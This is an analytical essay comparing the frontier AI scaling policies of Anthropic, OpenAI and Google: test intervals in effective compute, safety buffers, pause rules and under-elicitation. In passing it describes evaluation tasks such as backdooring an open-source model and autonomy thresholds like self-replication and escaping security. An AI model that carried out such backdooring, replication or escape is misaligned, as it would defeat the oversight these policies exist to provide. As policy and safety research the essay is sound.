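The promise could also affect the company's behaviour long before a pause became necessary. Amodei said that missing a safety deadline had to have direct consequences for Anthropic's ability to train models and ship products on time. He said the teams working on security, misuse prevention and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies competed to solve safety problems because solving them would allow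 further scaling.

The incentive may not lead to better safeguards, though, because a company eager to resume scaling can either finish its safety work sooner or settle for a weaker standard. Which it does depends on how precisely it has written the standard and on who checks the work.

The dialogue's participants also discussed whether a scaling policy was supposed to predict what a company would do or to bind it. One expected that companies afraid of being bound would leave out the most important decisions, and called Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 later an IOU. This participant preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments", in which a company would state when it would stop and when it would resume. The other agreed that this was a better concept, but thought it was basically what responsible scaling policies were already meant to be.

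### Whether a conditional promise can replace a pause

Some people also called for an immediate halt in 2023. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper about extinction risks from AI, cited the view of Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's AI taskforce, that stopping the race to scale was a crucial priority. Hubinger replied to pause advocates that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask developers and governments to adopt that condition. He thought a permanent stop was not yet realistic, and that the best way to get one would still be a scaling policy with conditions that were practically impossible to meet.

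Hubinger was right that a pause needs a condition for ending it, and Anthropic had supplied one for ASL-3. But his opponents also disagreed with him about whether developers should stop until they can show that it is safe to continue, as an immediate pause would require. Anthropic's policy lets developers continue until a test finds warning signs, so a danger that the tests miss does not lead to a pause.

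He did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. He hoped companies would first adopt policies, governments would then turn them into law, and researchers would later learn to verify a model's safety by understanding its inner workings. A model that might be able to seize control would then have to pass such a check before developers could scale further. He thought governments were good at handling cases where 80 percent of companies had committed to safety standards and the other 20 percent were continuing without them.

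At the start of 2025, a reviewer of Hubinger's post wrote that voluntary policies were unlikely to make companies pause on their own until they reached a reasonable level of safety. The reviewer thought the title's claim could be roughly right for policies enforced through international regulation, but was wrong for voluntary ones. Someone, apparently Hubinger, replied that government action was the second step in his account. The reviewer agreed that the post emphasised regulation but still thought the title misleading. By then, the reviewer thought it unlikely that 80 percent of companies would adopt reasonable policies if very powerful AI arrived soon, and doubted that the US would enforce them.

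Christiano was clearer about the limits from the start. He believed that policies like Anthropic's increased the chance of a pause and made work on safeguards more urgent. He thought it was well over 90 percent likely that the ASL-3 tests would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, though he called the tests "extremely rough and preliminary". He thought a global, lasting and well-enforced pause that also covered the production of some computing hardware would reduce the risk further, but that it was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger.

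He was less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone. If companies elsewhere kept building better hardware, developers might catch up faster once the pause ended, and some of the work might move to countries with laxer rules. A commenter replied that AI Impacts, a research group, had found no historical precedent for this kind of sudden catching up, and that further scaling would itself attract investment in more chips. Neither estimated how large the effects would be. The worry about work moving elsewhere is even stronger for a pause by one company, since its competitors may be in the same city.

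Christiano suggested that governments could instead limit how fast developers increased effective compute. Slower growth would help with the timing problem in Anthropic's scheme by giving testers more time to finish their work, and a legal limit would do this at every developer it covered.

### Whether the policy managed risk

Campos argued that Anthropic had skipped the most important step of risk management. An organisation normally sets a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be, lists everything that could cause it, estimates the risks, and reduces them below that limit. Anthropic instead began with a few dangerous abilities and attached safeguards to them. It called an ASL-3 model "unlikely" to survive in the outside world on its own, and Campos asked whether that meant one chance in ten, a hundred or a thousand.

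This criticism also applies to the condition for ending a pause. Anthropic could resume training once it had implemented the containment measures on its list, without having to estimate how much risk remained. Under the procedure Campos preferred, a company would have to keep improving its safeguards until the estimated risk fell below a limit it had published.

Such an estimate is much harder to produce for a language model than for a nuclear reactor. Campos noted that US regulators require reactor designs with an expected rate of core damage below one in 10,000 years, and that the industry began making these estimates in the 1970s with little data on failures. But he said engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands a language model. The forecasters and researchers he informally consulted put the annual probability of human extinction from an ASL-3 system at several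 percent, up to 5 percent. He did not say how many people he asked or how they reached their figures, so these numbers are weak evidence. His proposal that an independent panel estimate the chances of theft and misuse, and publish its methods, was more useful, and Anthropic could have adopted it without giving up its policy.

In a reply under the post, a commenter, apparently Hubinger again, conceded that existing policies were insufficient but said the disagreement was about whether adopting them would make better regulation easier to achieve later. The commenter expected many more opportunities for such regulation as AI became more important economically. Campos thought there was too little time to rely on gradual improvement. He also feared that policymakers would accept weak policies as sufficient, partly because of the word "responsible". He wanted companies to call the policies "Voluntary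 Safety Commitments" and to publish alongside them the rules they believed would be enough.

In March 2024, Anderson-Samways and colleagues were more positive about Anthropic's policy, though they made some of the same criticisms. They compared the policy with seven practices from the British government's guidance that they considered essential. They wanted other companies to copy the commitment to pause. They also approved of Anthropic's decision to set some targets for results, so that it could not satisfy the policy merely by following a procedure.

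Anderson-Samways and colleagues objected mainly that outsiders could not verify vague thresholds such as a "substantial" increase in risk. They found that the highest risk regulators in other industries tolerated for accidents killing at least 1,000 people ranged from one accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion. Anthropic's early guess at ASL-4 included models that had become the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that a model's risk would have to at least equal the existing risk, and cited an estimate that the existing annual risk of a biological attack on that scale was above 1 percent. On that reading, a model would reach ASL-4 only when its risk was about 100 times the most permissive limit in their survey.

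The comparison shows how much risk a vague phrase could permit, though it depends on an uncertain estimate and on a definition that Anthropic had called provisional. Their alternative would also have been difficult to apply. They suggested setting the ASL-3 threshold at one hundredth of the ASL-4 threshold, which would mean one catastrophe in a million years if a company chose the most permissive limit for ASL-4. No test available in 2024 could distinguish a model just above that level from one just below it. They acknowledged that such low probabilities are hard to measure and recommended descriptive thresholds alongside the numerical ones.

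Their other recommendations were easier to carry out. Anthropic had mentioned consulting governments only in the emergency clause, so they asked the company to inform the authorities whenever a model crossed a specified threshold. Anthropic had also mentioned external audits only for ASL-4. They wanted outside auditors to verify individual test results from ASL-3 onwards, which would have made it harder for the company to dismiss a true warning as a false alarm.

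Anderson-Samways and colleagues warned that, even with auditors, a company that paused alone could lose customers to a less careful competitor. They suggested that a developer whose model passed an important threshold might need to tell its competitors, who might then have to pause their own training to check for the same danger. *Coordinated Pausing* discussed how developers could stop together if one of them discovered a sufficiently dangerous model. Campos proposed that companies promise to follow stricter rules if every other large developer did the same, with reliable enforcement and government permission under competition law. The only coordination with other laboratories in Anthropic's ASL-3 measures was sharing red-teaming results and information about certain threats.

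## December 2023 to 2026: twofold and sixfold intervals at other developers

OpenAI published its own policy three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Both adopted the idea of testing a model whenever its effective compute had grown by a fixed factor, which was two for OpenAI and six for Google DeepMind. OpenAI removed the factor from its policy in April 2025 and has since tied its tests mainly to releases and stages of development.

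### OpenAI's test at every doubling

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included surviving without human help and doing AI research. In each category, OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical. It would give the model a pre-mitigation level, based on versions without safety measures that were fine-tuned for the misuse in question, and a post-mitigation level, based on the model with safety measures in place.

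OpenAI said it would test before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change". This "would include" testing whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The doubling rule was therefore a minimum, and OpenAI would have had to test more often if abilities rose quickly. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes firmer wording, apparently from OpenAI's summary, that the company "will evaluate" its frontier models at every doubling during training runs. OpenAI did not explain why it chose two, or how it would measure effective compute.

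One of its examples of a critical ability was a model's ability to find and validate a twofold improvement in compute efficiency on its own. Each such improvement would double the effective compute of the next training run on the same hardware, which is enough to require another round of tests.

OpenAI relied on forecasts rather than a specified safety buffer. Its restrictions applied if a model had reached a risk level or if OpenAI forecast that it would. In one of the beta's example scenarios, staff discover a much better prompting technique. They update their scaling estimates and project that the cybersecurity risk will become critical within six months, when a new model finishes training. Once the chief executive accepts the forecast, OpenAI has to stop training that model until its safety measures can keep the risk at high or below.

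Anthropic's forecasts had no such force. A correct forecast gives a developer six months in this scenario, far more than the 15 days a warning test gives in the worst case of the 120-day run. But thezvi thought the biggest danger in OpenAI's approach was failing to anticipate what was coming in the most dangerous situations, when something discontinuous happens. Frequent tests limit the harm from a bad forecast only if the warning tests trigger more than one doubling before the danger.

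### What the risk levels blocked

OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was rated medium or below after safety measures were applied. It could continue developing a model still rated high, but could work on one still rated critical only to improve its safety. Limiting a model to trusted customers could count as a safety measure.

The high level in OpenAI's biological category included models that enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a known biological threat. OpenAI could not release such a model without effective safety measures, but it could continue training it. OpenAI promised stronger security against theft by the time a model reached this level, but did not say it would stop training if the security was not ready. Anthropic's policy required training to stop in that situation.

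The two companies also set different thresholds for autonomy. Anthropic required ASL-3 safeguards at early signs that a model could replicate itself. A model reached OpenAI's critical level if it could profitably survive and replicate in the outside world with minimal instruction, escape its current security, or do AI research fully autonomously. OpenAI would have tested twice as often as Anthropic on a logarithmic scale of compute, but for some dangers it would have stopped training later.

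*OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, approved of deciding in advance how test results would affect security, release and development. It then withdrew most of this praise because of the risk levels, and expressed hope that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the final version.

OpenAI described pausing deployment or development as a "last resort (but potentially necessary)". An internal Safety Advisory Group would recommend responses and try to keep them as narrow as possible. The chief executive, or someone he designated, would decide with or without the group's involvement, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI also planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to test how well its emergency responses would withstand commercial pressure.

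### Google's sixfold interval and sixfold buffer

Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* set thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm in each area and set each CCL at the minimum abilities the model would need to cause that harm. One CCL described a model that could significantly accelerate research at a leading AI laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.

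Google aimed to evaluate its models "every 6x in effective compute" and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It hoped to have the framework in place by early 2025, so the interval was still a plan when Google published it.

According to a footnote, sixfold growth in effective compute corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The upper figure fits the rule of thumb that training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, since increasing both by the square root of six, about 2.45, increases compute sixfold.

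Google planned "early warning evaluations" that would flag a model if it might reach a CCL before the next round of testing. In another footnote, Google wrote that it wanted to be confident a model would trigger these tests before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL.

If the buffer is exactly sixfold, it is no larger than the interval. A model that just avoids triggering one round of tests can then reach the CCL, the dangerous level *T*, as the next round falls due. The condition derived for Anthropic's scheme then requires *g* times *u* to be at most 1, so Google has no allowance for growth during testing (*g*) or for tests that understate the model's capabilities (*u*). In the 120-day run, the test falls on day 45, the same day the model becomes dangerous.

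The word "confident" helps with one of these problems, because Google could be confident that its tests would trigger in time only if it allowed for imperfect elicitation when it set the pass mark. But that allowance does not provide time for testing, so Google would have to stop training during each round of tests or make the buffer larger than sixfold. A ninefold buffer would give it the same factor of 1.5 that Anthropic wanted.

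The fine-tuning interval has the same problem, since the interval and the buffer are both three months. Google also did not say how the two buffers would combine. Between two rounds, a model could gain almost sixfold in effective compute and almost three months of fine-tuning progress. Each gain would be within its own buffer, but together they might take the model past the CCL.

If a model triggered the warning tests before the safeguards were ready, Google said it would put further development or deployment on hold, "or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise warning test. A better test is a sensible response to a probable false alarm, but Anthropic had promised to pause first and investigate afterwards. Google could continue training while it worked on the test, though in the worst case there would be no compute left for that.

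### The three schedules compared

The table applies the 120-day run to all three companies. It assumes that the last tested model was just under the trigger and that each company had a buffer of exactly six.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute between rounds | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| Buffer in the published policy | not specified | 6 times, as an aim | at least 6 times, as a plan |
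| Largest safe value of *g* × *u* | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Day the test is due | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Days left before the model reaches *T* | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Rounds while effective compute grows 1,024 times | 10 | 5 | 3, with a fourth due at 1,296 times |

With a sixfold buffer, OpenAI could have underestimated a model by a factor of 1.5, let its effective compute double during testing, and still avoided overshoot. But nothing in the beta suggests that its warning tests would have triggered that early. If they triggered only 1.5-fold before the danger, a test at every doubling could come too late. A sixfold interval can be safer than a twofold one if its buffer is large enough, although a larger buffer also produces more false alarms.

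The companies' commitments also differed in strength. Anthropic promised to keep to its interval. OpenAI promised to test continually and said that this would include every doubling. Google described its interval only as a target, so it could have let effective compute grow tenfold between rounds without breaking a promise. Google also called the framework exploratory and expected it to change substantially.

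### OpenAI drops the compute multiple

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of the policy, does not set risk assessments at any multiple of compute. The twelve key changes listed in its change log do not include the end of the doubling rule. OpenAI does state in the log that it was giving safety drills lower priority, in favour of continuous attempts to defeat its own safeguards.

Under version 2, OpenAI ties most testing to deployment. It tests every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only its own staff will use it. It must also retest a model after a significant change in how people can use it, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, or when a minor update brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

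Each of these models goes through automated tests with thresholds that OpenAI sets in advance. If a model exceeds one, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies. The thresholds work somewhat like Anthropic's warning tests, but OpenAI does not say how far below the dangerous level they are, in compute or any other measure.

OpenAI explained the new tests in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2. It said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs", so it needed tests that it could run at that pace.

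This is a good argument for automated tests, but a weaker one against effective compute, which in principle also counts improvements in methods. It doesn't explain why OpenAI dropped the doubling rule. The beta already required tests after any non-trivial change in ability, and a company can keep a minimum schedule and add tests to it.

The loss of a fixed schedule matters most during training. OpenAI kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs strong security during development and effective safeguards before release. At Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Someone has to test an unfinished model to find out whether it is at Critical, but Version 2 requires OpenAI to test a checkpoint only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk during development. OpenAI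 gave up the regular tests that could have shown when to stop a training run, so if its forecast is wrong, the first full assessment may come when the model is ready for release.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called version 2 more sensibly structured than the beta and welcomed its attention to harm from a misaligned model that only staff were using. But the new text said little about how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and the paper concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

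### Adjusting safeguards to rivals

Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a system at High or Critical in that area without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. The beta had no such clause.

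A reasonable argument for this is that OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to help a terrorist who can already get the same help from another company's model. The argument does not apply to every danger, because a careless release elsewhere does not make OpenAI less likely to lose control of its own model.

The conditions are also less demanding than they look. OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk would rise. Once one dangerous model is widely available, each further one may add only a little risk, so several companies could each correctly judge that their own model adds little, yet together add a great deal. The requirement to remain more protective than the other developer sets no minimum, because that developer is whichever company has released a dangerous model with weak safeguards. If every developer had the same clause, all of them could end up with safeguards only slightly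 better than the worst developer's.

Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter on this point, since a rival's release could not make a model count as safe. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for part of its assessment. A model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot change that threshold. The release can only change the safeguards OpenAI requires for models that cross it.

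### From compute growth to stages and prediction error

In 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Legal compute thresholds help determine which models the framework covers, but it does not tie the timing of tests to growth in compute.

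Every six months, OpenAI will decide whether to update the risk report for each of its most capable models in the EU. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the Code's criteria. A serious incident or a material change in ability can require an earlier update. OpenAI also says that it "may from time to time" run quicker tests at suitable trigger points, such as the release of an updated model.

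The six-month check does little to prevent overshoot, because it concerns the reports on models already covered and the 120-day run could begin and end between two checks.

When OpenAI issued version 2, it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would develop the framework further to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level.

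By then, OpenAI was also monitoring models during training for signs of misbehaviour. The August post required this for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. Automated detectors examined every token and passed suspicious cases to more thorough checks, and OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. This monitoring runs continuously rather than at intervals, but it checks for actions such as unauthorised access and data theft. It can miss a dangerous ability that a model acquires but does not use during training.

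OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. This restores a formal check before staff use a model for practical work. But the research stage has no fixed amount of compute, so two training runs that differ tenfold in compute could each reach their first review at the end.

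On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for the industry. Developers would agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each one. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal built on an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and would use perplexity alongside other evaluations to set common benchmarks. With perplexity, OpenAI returned to a measure much closer to effective compute.

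Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss that scaling laws predict. If *L* is the average loss per token, measured with natural logarithms, perplexity is

$$e^{L}$$

A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4. Under the 2020 scaling-law fit, doubling the model's effective compute would lower its perplexity to 6.9, a fourfold increase to 6.5 and a sixfold increase to 6.2. So for a fixed set of test text, a perplexity threshold is also a threshold in effective compute measured through loss.

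Because developers can forecast loss fairly well, they could estimate before a training run whether it would cross such a threshold. They would still have to decide which perplexity is dangerous, and OpenAI did not propose a number. A perplexity threshold could also miss the improvements in reasoning that OpenAI described in 2025, since a model can become better at solving problems without becoming much better at predicting ordinary text. The other evaluations would have to detect those gains.

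## 2024: the first year of practice and the October revision

Anthropic first ran its full protocol on Claude 3 Opus, the largest of three models it released in March 2024. In June it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outperformed Opus, but Anthropic judged that effective compute had not increased enough to require the full protocol again. In October the company disclosed four departures from its policy and issued a second version, which kept the fourfold interval and dropped the sixfold safety buffer.

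### Claude 3 Opus, the first full round

Testers examined a version of Opus that refused fewer requests than the released version. They ran several rounds of tests, some on versions from earlier in training. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, both the tests and the elicitation improved over those rounds.

The autonomy evaluation used the five placeholder tasks from the 2023 policy, some in simplified form. Simplifying them was a sound way to save effort, because a model that fails the easier version would also fail the full one. Opus failed at least three of the five tasks and so stayed below the warning level. It passed a simplified version of one task, which was to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service that steals customers' access keys. In another, which was to plant a hidden harmful behaviour in an open-source language model, it put together a dataset and fine-tuned a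 smaller model, but could not get training to work across several processors.

Testers sometimes stopped before the tenth attempt if Opus kept failing without meaningful progress. Stopping early is riskier than running all ten attempts, because a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail five in a row 59 percent of the time. Testers who stop after five are relying on their judgment that the model was nowhere near succeeding.

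In biology, either of two results would have counted as a warning. One was a gain of more than 25 percent in accuracy when people below expert level answered weapons-related questions with the model's help instead of with Google alone. The other was a 25 percent improvement over Claude 2.1, an earlier model, on one of two sets of questions. In the human trial, the model saved people some time and improved their accuracy by an amount Anthropic called minor, but it did neither with the safeguards on. The comparison with Claude 2.1 is a poor measure of danger because it tracks progress between generations and gives little indication of how close a model is to being useful for a weapon. If Anthropic compared every model with its predecessor, four successive gains of 20 percent would double the score without triggering a warning.

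In cybersecurity, Opus scored 30 percent on one vulnerability-finding task. For a warning, a model had to have some success in at least two of six categories, and security experts had to judge that the transcripts showed a researcher's intuition. The experts saw that Opus had needed substantial hints, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

Opus did worse than Claude 2.1 on some experimental questions about biological design, which Anthropic took as a sign that testing had not brought out the model's full abilities. The testers were blunter in a separate report, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes. They expected that they had "substantially under-elicited" the model, and thought that removing its refusals might have damaged its abilities. So by Anthropic's own account *u*, the factor by which the tests understate a model, was above 1 by an unknown amount.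 Anthropic was relying on the margin in its thresholds to cover the difference.

In May, Anthropic pointed out in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that no clear line separates trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous ability from training the model to have it, so there may be no natural point at which to stop eliciting. The 2023 budget of 1 percent of the training cost had set such a line, though an arbitrary one. An internal team that looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety work had also raised the problem of under-elicitation with the board.

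### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, below the trigger

Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* says that the new model did not reach the fourfold threshold for running the full protocol. It gives no figure for the growth in effective compute and does not explain how the company measured it.

Sonnet was nevertheless much better than Opus at programming. Anthropic asked both models to write bug fixes and new features for open-source programs, and counted a problem as solved only if the finished code passed every test. Sonnet solved 64 percent and Opus 38 percent. Anthropic then used similar coding problems to assess Sonnet's autonomy. A model could therefore gain 26 percentage points on something close to a dangerous-capability test without triggering a full round of assessments. This shows that capabilities can change a good deal within a single fourfold interval. The trigger didn't necessarily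 fail, since a model that fixes most bugs may still be far from being able to spread on its own.

Anthropic tested Sonnet anyway because it believed it still had a lot to learn about evaluations and how often to run them. Staff ran automated tests of the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and measured how much it helped non-experts with related tasks. They also gave it capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises that require finding and exploiting a weakness. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested a near-final version and shared its results with its American counterpart. METR did an initial exploration of the model's autonomy. Sonnet was more capable than Opus in the risky areas but stayed below the warning levels, and Anthropic kept it at ASL-2.

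The trigger thus determined which tests the policy required, and perhaps what would follow from a bad result, but not whether Anthropic tested Sonnet. If Sonnet had exceeded a warning level, Anthropic planned to convene a council of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the lead testers and outside experts to consider closer testing or stronger protections, but it did not mention a pause.

### The four shortfalls

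On 15 October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of "the full letter" of its policy. The company identified these shortfalls in a review of its own conduct and concluded that all four posed minimal risk.

Anthropic had finished its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It said that testers had used the time to improve their elicitation. Three days in a quarter hardly matter, but the same delay would matter more in a test triggered by compute growth. In the 120-day run that ends at 16 times the effective compute of the last tested model, three days would be a fifth of the 15 days between the test and the dangerous level.

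Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy. It thought the new tasks were better, and that the 2023 text was ambiguous about whether it had to change the policy first.

Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic named best-of-N (taking the best of several answers) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason in steps). The second omission is surprising, because results from GPT-3 had already shown how much the technique can matter. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) said that such techniques might have produced "slightly better" performance, a milder description than the Opus testers had given. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's stress-testing team offered a way to reconcile the two descriptions. The tests had significantly understated the model's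 abilities, the commenter said, but the model was so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across. The post also considered it unlikely that Opus would have crossed them, but rejected the company's claim that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

The last shortfall is the most serious for the original scheme. In one unnamed domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It said current techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. But if the size of the buffer, *B*, is unknown, nobody can check whether testing at every fourfold increase in compute is frequent enough, even if every test is on time.

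In October, Anthropic considered the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. In May it had written that each new generation of models had emergent capabilities, which made the next generation unusually hard to anticipate. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the October one refers only to the abilities Anthropic was testing.

The autonomy tests may also have had little buffer. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commenter noted that the 2023 policy had defined an ASL-3 model by a 50 percent success rate on tasks of this kind, and that Anthropic had then set its warning level at 50 percent of five such tasks. If the five tasks are a fair sample, a model that can pass exactly half of all such tasks has an even chance of passing two or fewer of the five, and so of reaching the ASL-3 level without a warning. The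 commenter acknowledged that counting one success in ten attempts as a pass might have added some margin. The post had accused Anthropic of treating the definition of ASL-3 as only a warning level, but withdrew the charge after this exchange because the text had been ambiguous.

### Version 2.0: an argument in place of fixed tests

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, took effect on the day of the disclosures. It now used "ASL" only for safeguards, and it defined two "Capability Thresholds" for the abilities that require stronger ones. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain or use CBRN weapons, beyond what they could do with the online resources of 2023. It crosses the second if it can do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

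Self-replication alone no longer required ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had decided that the abilities it originally considered did not need them, and it turned the old threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further tests and faster preparation.

An assessment begins with a preliminary check of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that was comprehensively assessed. A model meets this standard if effective compute has grown at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques have accumulated. It must then undergo a comprehensive assessment, which the Responsible Scaling Officer can also order for a model that doesn't meet the standard. Otherwise the policy requires no further testing.

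In the comprehensive assessment, testers must make an affirmative case that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in widely accessible post-training techniques. They map the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe and run tests meant to show that it lacks the necessary skills. They must also show that attackers with realistic resources could not get enough help from it, assuming these attackers may have stolen the weights. Finally, they informally forecast how much the results will improve before the next round.

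The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is good enough. If it is not, Anthropic acts as though the model has crossed the threshold, gives it ASL-3 safeguards and tests whether it needs still stronger ones. This is a real improvement on the 2023 version, which let Anthropic continue in doubtful cases because a model stayed at its level until a test result triggered a move to the next one. Version 2.0 requires stronger safeguards in those cases, provided that the two executives acknowledge the doubt.

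Anthropic explained the changes in a changelog. Tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or trigger too early, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Specific methods, such as the 1 percent elicitation budget, could become outdated, so testers would instead try to match the effort they expected from attackers. Anthropic still aspired to a sixfold buffer, but the science was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer the company needed. It lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six because frequent rounds had crowded out better assessments.

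The admission about the buffer is candid, but it does not explain why the fourfold interval stayed the same. Not knowing how far a model is from danger is normally a reason to test more often.

A figure elsewhere in version 2.0 allows a rough check of the new schedule. Anthropic estimated informally that from 2018 to 2024, improvements in post-training were worth about a threefold increase in effective compute each year. It planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the initial stage of training on text, and to count post-training gains by the calendar. A model can therefore come close to both triggers at once without setting off either. If post-training gains continue at the estimated rate, total growth since the last comprehensive assessment could reach almost

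$$4 \times 3^{1/2} \approx 6.9$$

With the old three-month limit, the largest undetected growth was 4 × 3^(1/4), or about 5.3 times. The longer interval raised it from a little below the old sixfold buffer to a little above it, before any allowance for testing time or weak elicitation.

### Deciding within about a month

Anthropic wanted to finish the assessment and make the decision, ideally within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. Version 2.0 does not require training to stop while this work is under way. In the 16-fold, 120-day run, effective compute is four times the old level on day 30 and eight times on day 60.

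The table shows how far other runs of the same length would get before the decision, if training continues at a constant speed.

| Effective compute at the end of the run, relative to the last assessed model | Day the run reaches 4 times | Effective compute 30 days later |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 60 | 6 times |
| 16 times | 30 | 8 times |
| 32 times | 15 | 12 times |
| 64 times | 7.5 | 20 times |

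The last column also shows how far below the threshold the previous model would have needed to be for the decision to come in time, even if the tests missed nothing. The old sixfold buffer would have been just enough for the slowest run. In the 16-fold run, a model with that buffer would be a third above the dangerous level by day 60.

Anthropic could avoid this by testing faster, or by slowing or stopping the run during the assessment. It could also act on the forecasts, although it said they needed improvement before it could rely on them to judge risk.

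A footnote in Anthropic's policy also lets the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than the default fourfold increase until ASL-3 measures are in place, if a model is "just barely below" a threshold. If a model were threefold below the threshold, a 16-fold run would cross it on day 22.5, before the next comprehensive assessment had begun. A twofold cap would stop the run on day 15, short of the threshold, regardless of how long the tests took.

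A cap of this kind is better protection than a test in the middle of a run. But the officer only "may" impose one, and has to know roughly how far the model is from the threshold, which Anthropic had just said it could not predict with confidence. The footnote also oddly applies to models that have passed the assessment. Testers are supposed to demonstrate that a model is "sufficiently below" a threshold, which hardly describes a model just barely below it.

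### When the safeguards are not ready

If a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic cannot put in place immediately, the company first looks for interim measures that are faster or simpler to implement but must give the same level of assurance as the full standard. For a model already on sale, Anthropic might block some answers, send questions on certain subjects to a weaker model or make its automatic monitoring more sensitive. For security, it might move the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the measures and share the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

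If interim measures cannot reduce the risk enough, Anthropic withdraws the model from sale and replaces it with one below the threshold. If the problem is security, it deletes the weights. Both rules are firmer than their 2023 counterparts, which let existing customers keep access at first and left the decision to delete weights to a meeting. But Anthropic's own executives would judge whether interim measures were adequate, and the company expected that the availability of such measures would make these restrictions rarely necessary.

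Under the new pause rule, if a model requires ASL-3 security that is not yet in place, Anthropic will not train another model with comparable or greater capabilities, which it defined as "1x or more in Effective Compute". Staff monitor the new model's capabilities during pretraining and pause training if they match those of the first model. Training can resume once Anthropic has implemented the security standard and established that it is sufficient for the new model, even if the safeguards against misuse are not ready.

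In the 16-fold run, the new model catches up with the old one on day 7.5. So if Anthropic already knows that the old model needs better security, it has to stop training the new one long before the fourfold trigger. The rule avoids the overshoot that a coarse interval allows, because it compares the new model with one that Anthropic has already assessed.

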